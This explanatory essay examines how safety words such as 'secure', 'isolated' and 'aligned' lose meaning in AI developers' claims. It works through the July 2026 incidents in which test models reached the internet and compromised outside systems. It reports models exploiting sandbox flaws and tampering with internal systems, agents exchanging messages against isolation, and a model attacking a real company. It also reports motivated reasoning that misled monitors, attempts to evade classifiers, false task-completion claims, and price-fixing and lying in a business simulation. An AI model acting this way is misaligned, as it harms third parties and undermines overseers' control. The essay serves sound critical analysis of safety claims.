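# Restricting words such as “secure”, “isolated” and “aligned” in AI safety claims

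## What a safety word tells a reader, and how it loses meaning

AI developers describe their systems with words such as “secure”, “isolated” and “aligned” in technical reports, on product pages and in contracts. A reader who cannot inspect the system often has little else to go on. One proposed remedy is to restrict these words, so that a developer could write “secure” only while it has specific evidence for the claim. A controlled vocabulary is a list of words with fixed meanings and rules on when a writer may use each. Other fields, including product labelling, intelligence analysis and climate science, have long used such lists.

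Take an ordinary sentence of the kind: “the agent runs in a secure, isolated environment”. An agent is an AI model that acts on a computer, running commands and editing files, and the environment is the real or simulated machine where it does so. From those eight words a reader could take any of these claims:

- The agent's program cannot read or change the memory of other programs on the same machine.
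- The agent has no connection to the internet, or reaches only a short list of addresses.
- Outsiders cannot break in.
- The agent cannot break out, even if it looks for a flaw and knows how to exploit one.
- Nothing valuable sits inside, such as passwords or customer records.
- Somebody competent tried to breach the environment and failed.
- Staff watch it and would notice a breach.
- All this holds for the version running today, and not just for the one the engineers checked last spring.
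- The engineers meant it to be so.

Almost none of these claims follows from the others. The claim about what the engineers meant is by far the weakest, and it may be the only one the writer could defend. The claim about memory uses an accepted technical sense of isolation. CSF Tools' *SC-39*, a control from the US government's catalogue of security measures, requires a separate execution domain for each running process, which a system can provide by giving each process its own address space. A developer could fully meet that requirement on a machine with an open internet connection. “Isolated” would then be true, but it wouldn't reassure readers worried about breaches like those of test environments in July 2026.

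Sources define “secure” differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. A box that keeps hackers out may therefore still let an agent escape. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, defines security more broadly as “freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets” with unacceptable consequences, and requires the system's stakeholders to specify which assets and consequences they mean. Until they do, the definition is incomplete. To complete it, a claim must state its scope, meaning the version, conditions, threats and dates to which it applies. Readers cannot look up these details in NIST's *Glossary*, which carries a notice that its entries are not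 “official” definitions and that many terms have several.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence for it. SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, takes a similar definition from a 2010 NATO document, which adds that the confidence comes from a planned set of activities. In this sense, a developer who writes “secure” on a hunch has no assurance, even if the hunch is right. An overstatement is a claim that leads readers to expect more than the evidence supports. As the memory example shows, a writer can overstate a claim using only true words.

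### Four kinds of rule

People who want to control safety language may have different rules in mind. The simplest is a ban on the word. Anyone can check compliance with a text search, but the ban applies even to developers who have good evidence for their claims.

A definition makes clear which of the nine claims the writer is making. There is some demand for definitions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than twenty leaders and experts, includes harmonized terminology among the field's priorities, though not among the ten areas those participants scored as most important. A definition removes ambiguity but doesn't directly prevent false claims, though it makes them easier to catch because critics know what would refute them.

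A rule can also require evidence before anyone makes a safety claim. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers claim improved safety only after "differential" progress, meaning a gain in safety beyond what a generally more capable model would bring. How well such a rule works depends on what counts as evidence and who checks it.

Finally, a rule can replace the word with a measurement. Instead of “isolated”, the developer writes that two testers spent forty hours trying to leave the environment and did not succeed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller change of this kind. Anyone reporting the share of harmful prompts that got past a model would call it an “observed frequency” or a “sample proportion” instead of a “probability”, which can lead readers to generalise beyond the prompts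 in the test. A measurement is harder to inflate than an adjective, but readers still have to judge whether forty hours is a lot of testing.

### What a word is worth, in numbers

How much should a reader learn from “secure”? Suppose that half of all systems are sound, meaning that they have the property the reader cares about, and that developers write “secure” of 90% of the sound systems and 60% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio of the word is how much more often writers apply it to systems that have the property than to systems that lack it: here 90/60, or 1.5. Bayes' rule then gives

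odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio.

The odds that the system is sound are 1 to 1 before reading and 1.5 to 1 afterwards, so a word that sounds certain has raised the reader's belief only from 50% to 60%.

Suppose that under a strict rule, developers write “secure” of only 60% of the sound systems and 6% of the unsound ones. The ratio of these rates is 10, and a reader who sees the word can be 91% confident that the system is sound. Readers also learn from the word's absence. A system without it now has a 30% chance of being sound, compared with 20% under the loose rule, because almost every sound system carried the label then. For 100 systems, the counts are as follows.

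| Practice | What the reader sees | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rule | “secure” | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| | no word | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Strict rule | “secure” | 30 | 3 | 91% |
| | no word | 20 | 47 | 30% |
| Strict rule, “hardened” left free | “secure” | 30 | 3 | 91% |
| | “hardened” only | 15 | 27 | 36% |
| | neither word | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Under the strict rule, twenty sound systems lack the word, up from five, and a buyer who insists on it will reject all twenty.

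The last three rows show substitution, in which a restricted message moves to another word, a colour, an image or an implication. Cigarette makers did something similar when they could no longer use the word "light" and turned to pack colours. Suppose that developers who may no longer write "secure" write "hardened" wherever they would once have written "secure". A reader who distinguishes the two words is better off than before. But a reader who treats them as synonyms sees a reassuring word on 75 systems, of which 45 are sound. That is 60%, the same as before the rule, even though every developer has obeyed it. A reader who gives "hardened" the trust that "secure" used to earn does even worse on the systems labelled only "hardened", because the rule has removed the best-supported cases from that group and only 36% of the remaining systems are sound.

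The strict rule works only if developers use “secure” more often for sound systems than for unsound ones. Making the word rare is not enough. If developers cannot tell the two kinds of system apart and call 30% of each “secure”, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the reader learns nothing from the word. Those developers lack discrimination, which is how well a writer's judgments separate cases that turn out true from cases that turn out false. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. A forecaster who gives every system a 50% chance of being sound, when half of them are, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

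The Brier score, a common mark for forecasts, mixes the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and a low score is good. If c is a stated confidence and p(c) the share of statements at that confidence that prove true, then

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c)).

The left-hand term is calibration error. The right-hand term, refinement, is the uncertainty that remains after the forecast. If a reader's beliefs match the table exactly, calibration error is zero and the whole score is refinement, which is 0.25 without the word, 0.22 under the loose rule and 0.17 under the strict one. Ren and colleagues found that researchers who compare AI models by Brier score, and think they are comparing calibration, are mostly ranking the models by accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation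 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1%. Researchers who rely on the Brier score can therefore call a model “well calibrated” without having checked its calibration.

The lock icon in a browser's address bar shows how a signal's likelihood ratio can fall while its definition stays the same. The lock means that the connection uses HTTPS, so nobody on the network can read or alter the traffic. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues recalled that people had once treated HTTPS as a sign of an honest website, with some reason, because fraudsters found the necessary certificate hard to get. Then certificates became easy to get, and malicious sites acquired them too. Browsers still applied the lock correctly, and it remained excellent evidence that a connection was private, but it had become nearly worthless as evidence that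 a site was honest, which was what many users cared about. A word's likelihood ratio therefore depends on which property the reader takes it to indicate. Felt and colleagues also found a mobile browser that displayed a green shield on every page whatever the state of the connection, which gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

For a time, Google's Chrome browser printed the word “Secure” beside the lock icon on HTTPS sites. The designers had tested text labels in the hope of helping newcomers, but critics were still objecting some nine months after the launch, according to The SSL Store's *Why Chrome Tells You That HTTPS Sites are “Secure”*. Google later reported a study in which only 11% of participants knew what the lock meant. It began testing a neutral icon in the lock's place and kept the warning “Not Secure” for sites without HTTPS. Google announced the lock's replacement in Chromium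 Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). By then, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the lock, according to a passage quoted by 9to5Google. Google had in effect stopped making the positive claim and kept the negative one, which readers were less likely to read too much into.

### How words inflate

People can inflate a word's meaning without intending to deceive anyone. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to programmers who named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. He called these names “wishful mnemonics”. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown, and “may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself”. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could then be persuaded that G0034 performs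 some part of understanding. His best example, preserved in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, is the program of that name, which he said caused “a lot of needless excitement and distraction” and should have been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

A wishful mnemonic presents a design goal as a result. Khlaaf finds the same mistake in the word "aligned". Aligning a system means making its goals and behaviour match human values, and she argues that in engineering terms this is a requirement, a statement of what somebody wants from the system. Safety engineering begins with the harm a system may do while meeting its requirements. In her example of a self-driving car, "Position yourself in the correct lane for the turn" is a requirement. The matching safety rule forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake,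 accelerate or swerve harder than a stated limit. A car could meet the requirement every time and still break the safety rule. Many alignment researchers would answer that the values they have in mind include avoiding harm. Khlaaf replies that good intentions in a specification do not replace the search for hazards. She seems right about this, because a reader cannot tell from the word "aligned" alone whether anyone made that search.

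*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends McDermott's point to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, as with the “General Language Understanding Evaluation”. When a model beats the human score, newspapers report that computers understand language better than people do. AI systems have since gained much of the ability those headlines described, but the scores at the time did not show that they had it.

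Benchmarks labelled as safety tests often measure general ability. Ren and colleagues took the results of 26 chat models on tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. On around half of the safety benchmarks they checked, the ranking of models closely followed the ranking on capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences and is therefore a common measure of “alignment”. That is higher than the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests, which is 67.5%. A developer who trains a larger model can therefore publish a better alignment score without having done any work on alignment. Ren and colleagues call it “safetywashing” to present such gains as progress in safety.

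“Robust” is the least clear of the safety words in these data, because researchers use it both for resistance to tricky test questions and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. Robustness rose with capability on one benchmark of tricky questions, with a correlation of 81.5%, but fell on three jailbreak benchmarks, with correlations between −28% and −43%. Two developers could both write “more robust than our last model” and mean results that tend to move in opposite directions. A gain that correlates highly with capability can still be real, and users benefit if larger models produce fewer falsehoods. But knowledge useful for weapons also rose with capability, with correlations above 80%, so a better score on one safety test is poor evidence that total risk went down.

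Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In the rest, "safe" means roughly what the test's designers took it to mean. About 89% use a fixed dataset, which makes models easy to compare, but a model may have seen the questions in training, and a pass covers only the prompts tested. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, which counts minor and serious failures the same. Only 34% specify which risks they leave out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative, though no plausible coding error would raise that 34% to well over half.

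The same review includes a calculation that shows how much a safety score can differ from the harm a reader worries about. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common in the conversation logs, so the formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The review prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The result measures exposure, not injury, and does not account for how serious each kind of harm is.

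Safety claims tend to lose their scope when people summarize them. An engineer might write, “In a two-week test of version 3, with the network disabled, outside testers did not leave the container.” The summary for managers says that testers could not escape the container, and the product page calls the container “secure” and “isolated”. Each editor cut details that looked unnecessary but defined the scope of the claim. Mitchell gives a real example. IBM's scientists knew that their Watson system did not understand text as people do, but the company's site advertised that it “understands context and nuance in seven languages”. Mitchell argues that such language, even as shorthand, misleads the public and can also shape how experts think without their noticing. A claim can also lose its scope without being reworded. NIST warns that reusing a system in a new setting may violate the assumptions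 on which people had judged it trustworthy. The old report remains accurate about the old setting, but readers apply it to the new one.

Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing: companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure; researchers want grants that funders reserve for safety; and work from a well-known safety team passes as safety work by association. Competition adds to the pressure. Under the loose rule in the table, readers put the chance that a product is sound at 60% if it is called "secure" and 20% if it isn't. A developer with a sound system but unfinished evidence therefore loses a lot of credibility by leaving the word out while rivals use it, and a developer with an unsound system has the same incentive to include it. As more unsound systems carry the word, its likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 towards 1. Once developers apply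 it to 90% of both sound and unsound systems, it no longer helps readers distinguish them, and a developer who wants to stand out needs a stronger word.

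## The word “isolated” and the test-environment breaches of July 2026

In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems over the internet. Both companies had meant to keep those models off the open internet. Both published follow-up reports, so readers can compare the word “isolated” with what investigators later found.

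OpenAI (2026) made its disclosure on 21 July. Its models had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and the main victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote that its benchmarks run in “a highly isolated environment”, and in the same sentence it named an exception. The models could install software packages through a service on OpenAI's own network, which fetched the packages from public collections. By naming this permitted network path, OpenAI was more candid than a developer who writes only “isolated” on a product page. But “highly” doesn't specify how isolated the environment is, and a reader who doesn't know what a package service does will probably forget the exception.

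A week later, in an update of 28 July, OpenAI narrowed the wording to say that the environment “did not provide the models with direct Internet access”. By adding “direct”, it acknowledged that an indirect route existed. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the models had got round “controls intended to isolate them from the internet”. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary from the same day, refers to “controls designed to isolate them”.

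The August wording is weaker than the July update's, which isn't an improvement. An engineer could test whether an environment gives direct access and could prove OpenAI wrong, but "intended to isolate" only describes what the engineers meant to do, so no breach can refute it. The phrase does little harm in an account of a failure, because nobody reads it as a promise there. But a reader would learn almost nothing from it in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

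Stronger words also remained in use. One heading in the technical report reads that evaluations like ExploitGym “were conducted in a secure environment”, but much of the text beneath it describes what OpenAI intended the controls to do. The heading also appears in the table of contents, so someone who only skims the report will read that the environment was secure, even though the report is about a breach.

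Other writers left out the exception. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes OpenAI's models as breaking out of “an isolated test environment”. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called it “a sealed sandbox”, a sandbox being a closed-off computer in which developers run a model's actions. “Sealed” is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in its disclosure. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make a rival's engineering sound better than it was, so the exception seems to have been lost in summarising, as qualifications often are.

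### What Anthropic had told its models

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. On 30 July it reported that Claude had got into real systems without permission in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations, and the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

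In every case Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. This was false, because a misconfiguration had left access open in test environments run with Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. Anthropic attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither knew about it until the review. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries an editor's correction stating that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not “escape”, because the environment was already online. Calling such an environment “isolated” naturally leads people to write that the model escaped, which misdescribes what it did.

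Anthropic found that Claude had used a connection to break into somebody's systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. This is the rate of detected break-ins, not the rate at which isolation failed. An environment can stay wrongly connected for months without any model using the connection. A search for break-ins would then find nothing, even though the sentence “you have no internet access” was false the whole time.

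In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The AI agent Anthropic used for the July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar or worse severity turned up.

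Anthropic's July statement that it had reviewed a given number of runs and identified three incidents remained accurate, but readers who took it to mean that only three had occurred were wrong, because the search had missed a fourth. METR (2026) made the limits of a similar statement about its own tests clearer, writing on 31 August that it had done “an initial scan” and “currently” had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. The statement would have been more useful if METR had said how many runs it had scanned. Still, a reader who knows how Anthropic missed the fourth incident can discount “an initial scan” accordingly, which would not be possible with “our evaluations are isolated”.

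### Three meanings of “isolated”

A developer who calls a test environment isolated may mean that engineers designed it to keep the model in, that someone set up this particular copy according to the design, or that someone tested the boundary and found that it held. These claims need different evidence, and the July cases differ in which of them failed.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | OpenAI's environment | Anthropic's environments |
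|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to be isolated | A design that lists every permitted connection | Yes, with an exception for packages | Yes, the tests called for no internet access |
| Configured to be isolated | A dated inspection of the running environment | No direct access, as designed | No, a misconfiguration left access open |
| Tested and found to be isolated | A record of who tried to get out, how hard they tried and what happened | OpenAI reports a test, but staff had seen contrary evidence since May | No full check of access paths beforehand |

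Anthropic could have defended only the claim about design. In its August post, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A review of its recent internal tests had also found various misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising anything outside the sandbox. So the mistake with Irregular was not the only one of its kind, and a developer who assumes that an environment is configured as designed will sometimes be wrong.

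OpenAI's claim to have tested its environment is harder to assess. In the August summary OpenAI wrote that it “had tested and validated this sandbox”, but did not say who had tested it, when, or against what kind of attack. Events after the test had already cast doubt on it before the breach. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw models on the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that models had tampered with an internal system. They made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day models were back on the internet. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

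A claim that a system is “isolated” should also say what it is isolated from. OpenAI described its sandboxes as separate from the public internet and from its own internal infrastructure, and in most tests it also intended the agents to have no contact with one another. All three separations failed in July.

### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI brought in reviewers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that, contrary to one of the assurances, roughly 1,200 agents “meant to be fully isolated from one another” had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

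The reviewers reached no conclusion on the other assurances, because their terms did not cover them. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The earlier events in training, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned repairs were out of scope. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or set out to confirm its claims. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word for “secure environment” and “tested and validated”. The security company CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI validate its account of the incident, but knowing what the models did does not establish whether anyone had good grounds beforehand to call the environment isolated.

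This is not a criticism of the reviewers, who explained the limits of their work at length. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but the reviewers reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Still, readers who see “independent investigation” beside “secure environment” may wrongly assume that the investigators examined the environment's security.

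Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to the narrow dates and to OpenAI's not knowing that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. The word “isolated” hides this failure particularly well, because some readers will take it to imply that somebody is watching. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

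In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR, an outside organization, to investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks and with wide access to transcripts and staff.

### What an evidence rule would have caught

Suppose both companies had followed a rule against writing “isolated”, or anything equivalent, without current evidence. Such a rule would catch a failure like Anthropic's. In July Anthropic wrote that careful validation of “all internet access paths” before the tests began, together with live monitoring of the logs, would have helped to surface the problem sooner. If an engineer had tried each path and found one that worked, the rule would have barred anyone from writing “no internet access”.

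However, the rule would have had to be broader than most people would think to make it. The false statement was in a prompt that no customer or regulator was meant to read, so a rule for public claims would not have covered it. The rule would also have had to name who holds the evidence, because when two companies share a test, each can assume the other has checked. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, which also addresses the problem that a check is out of date as soon as somebody changes a setting.

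In OpenAI's case the same check would have achieved much less. On 9 July the company's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, so the environment would presumably have passed a check for direct access. The writer would have had to replace “highly isolated” with something like “no direct internet access, but packages available through an internal service”. This wording is more accurate and might have led a sceptical colleague to ask how safe the service was. But the models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, which the check would not have revealed.

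Suppose that, of 100 test environments, 10 have an open connection by mistake, 20 have a hidden flaw that the model inside could exploit, and 70 would contain the model. A check for open connections removes the first 10. Of the 90 that could still be called isolated, 78% would contain the model, up from 70% of the original 100. If a more capable model could exploit hidden flaws in 60 of those 90, only 30 of them, or 33%, would contain it, even though neither the settings nor the wording of the claim had changed. A claim of isolation therefore has to specify the model as well as the environment, and it needs new evidence when a stronger model is introduced. OpenAI wrote that its controls had reflected its “understanding of the threat at the time”, which fairly describes how such a claim becomes outdated.

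A stricter rule would require an actual attempt to break out. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model itself probe the sandbox, under close human supervision, before the scored runs begin. This might have exposed OpenAI's flaw, since OpenAI's models did find it. But they used a great deal of computing power in the search, and according to Wijk and colleagues the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. A trial with a few dozen could easily have missed the flaw, and based on that trial OpenAI could then have honestly but wrongly written “tested and found to be isolated”.

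In OpenAI's case, the rule most likely to have worked is one that withdraws the word when contrary evidence appears. Staff saw models on the internet in late May, about six weeks before the July breach began. If that observation had automatically suspended “isolated”, nobody would have needed to understand the flaw before dropping the word. A defender of the word could have objected that the May events came from training runs and that the models used a different flaw in July. Those differences matter somewhat for a claim about one flaw, but very little for a claim about the environment, which relied on the same kind of package service throughout.

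It would have been harder to get the observation to whoever was responsible for the claim that the environment was “isolated”. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not understand what the earlier activity meant, and a rule about wording would have depended on the same poor communication. If the rule also let the company remove “isolated” and continue the test, the record would be more accurate, but the models could still get out. To prevent a breach, the rule would have to make the company stop the test when it could no longer use the word.

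### When the model reads the claim

Both people and Claude read the false statement in Anthropic's prompts that Claude had no internet access. In July Anthropic argued that Claude therefore mistook the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise. If so, a false claim of isolation is itself a hazard, because it gives the system that the isolation is supposed to contain one less reason to be cautious.

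By September Anthropic had partly withdrawn this explanation. It wrote that it should have avoided “such strong claims about what Claude believed” when its only basis was what Claude had said. The researchers had shown fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from that model's run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly reached that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise included it.

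So the false sentence cannot be the only cause, but it probably contributed. When the researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 transcript with a line stating unambiguously that a system was live on the public internet, the model gave up its original plan every time, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker hints had changed what it wrote about its surroundings without much changing what it did. Since a clear true statement can make the model abandon a plan, it is plausible that a clear false one can encourage it to continue.

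The error could also have spread to the safeguards. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An unchecked claim in the prompt would have passed through the model's reasoning into the monitors' assessment.

Anthropic now advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as “You should not access the internet”, rather than as claims like “You do not have internet access”. This is sensible because an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas the claim becomes false. Testers still need to check the network. In further reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript, a reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, and 40% of the time when it came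 three steps earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the start may have little effect by the end.

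## “Aligned” and “very low risk” in developers' model reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed its breach and six days before Anthropic disclosed its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described it as “our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit” and assessed its alignment risk as “very low”. Three weeks later Anthropic raised the risk grade to “low”. The audit claim, which names a test and a comparison, needed no correction.

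Nobody has a test for whether a model is aligned that is comparable to checking whether a machine reaches the internet, and people who use the word “aligned” don't agree on what such a test would check.

### Four meanings of “aligned”

Someone who calls a model aligned may mean that it does what its user wants, follows its developer's rules, has good aims, or scores well on a test of behaviour. A model can be aligned in one sense and not in another. For example, a model that helps a user commit fraud does what the user wants but fails in the other senses. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four failures of leading models in simulated high-stakes work, including assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower could be acting on aims that many people would call good, against the wishes of the organisation that deployed it.

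Developers often use “aligned” to mean that a model meets their own standards. OpenAI wrote in its card for the older model GPT-5.2 that reasoning lets its models follow the policies it has set, helping them “act in line with our safety expectations”. Anthropic wrote that it trained Opus 5 with the aim of making its behaviour fit Claude's constitution, the company's published statement of the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic's sentence describes a goal of training rather than a result, which was Khlaaf's objection to the word “aligned”.

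The Opus 5 card does contain results, and they support the four meanings to different degrees.

| Meaning of “aligned” | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the user wants | When the model broke rules, it did so to finish the user's task | It confidently gave answers it was unsure of, in a “surprising number” of cases |
| Follows the developer's rules | It scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution | It occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions |
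| Has good aims | Monitoring found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight | Good behaviour is compatible with more than one set of aims |
| Scores well on the audit | It beat three earlier Claude models on a variety of measures | The score covers only the situations in the audit |

The attempts to get around restrictions and the rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. That rate is low, but a hundred million responses could still include almost 10,000 attempts.

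Anthropic added that these attempts served the user's task and not “any independent goal”, which is reassuring to readers who fear that models have secret plans. But on 31 August, Anthropic named two alignment issues behind the July incidents, motivated reasoning and a “willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task”, and noted that it had described both in earlier system cards. Anthropic had therefore counted the model's focus on the task in its favour in July and against it in August. Both judgements are reasonable, because the first is about the model's aims and the second is about what it will do to achieve them, but the word “aligned” covers both.

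### What “most aligned” adds and leaves out

The full sentence about Opus 5 is much better than “Opus 5 is aligned”. It names the test, so critics can ask what the test contains. It compares the model with others from the same company, and “to date” limits the claim to the time of writing. A reader could refute it by finding an earlier Claude model with a better score.

The ranking does not measure how well the model behaves overall, because the best of several models may still misbehave often. It also depends on how Anthropic built the audit. In such audits, one AI model typically puts the tested model through many invented situations and another grades the transcripts, so the developer decides which situations to include and how much each kind of misbehaviour counts.

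Those choices can decide which model ranks highest. On 1 September, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5.1 as a “slight regression” from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 helped with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more easily accepted users' claims to have authorisation. However, it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A company that wants an agent to stay within its instructions might sensibly prefer Mythos 5.1 despite its worse overall score.

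The September card also has sections on possible blind spots in the audit and on attempted cyberattacks outside the scope of a task, neither of which appeared in the July card. Opus 5 received its “most aligned” label before Anthropic had examined the July incidents, and a good score is weak evidence about a kind of misbehaviour that the test wasn't designed to find.

Comparisons with an older model can also shift when that model is updated. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.2 card that its figures for earlier models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the figures published at launch. The claim “safer than the last model” is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which version of the older model was used.

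The announcement of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much the choice of test matters. Anthropic wrote that the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was “low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8”, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because it is the same underlying model. Its examples of misaligned behaviour were deception and cooperation with a user's misuse. Around the same time, Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending business, described Fable 5 as “a step back” after the improvement it had seen in Opus 4.8 (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

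According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, and lied to suppliers about having rival quotes. With only twelve runs each, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to price-fixing. Even if the difference is real, both companies could be right, because a model can behave much like its predecessor across a broad audit but worse when it is trying to make money. Anthropic named its test and linked to the details, but a reader who remembered only “low” would not have expected the cartels.

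### What a clean test supports

Developers often report that a test found no failures at all. How much this shows depends mainly on the number of trials. If a model fails at a true rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

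The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. If customers used the model a million times a day, this result could not rule out 3,000 failures a day. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.01%.

The bound means only that a clean result would be surprising if the failure rate were above 0.3%. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on what was known about the model before the test.

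It also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If an automated grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 situations, each reworded 50 times, the model may treat all versions of a situation alike. The test then provides little more evidence than 20 trials would, for which the bound is about 14%. Developers who report only the total number of prompts can make a test look far stronger than it was.

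The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's claim that it had made Fable 5 “safe for general use”. Here “safe” mainly concerns misuse. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. If discoveries came at a steady hourly rate, that result could not rule out one discovery per 333 hours of similar effort, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because attackers learn as they go. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window.

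Anthropic disclosed that progress itself. It also wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch. That aim is sensible, but few readers would guess it from the word “safe”. The announcement reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's harmful cyber requests, even when the tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. These were single requests without follow-up, and Anthropic did not say how many there were, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the compliance rate.

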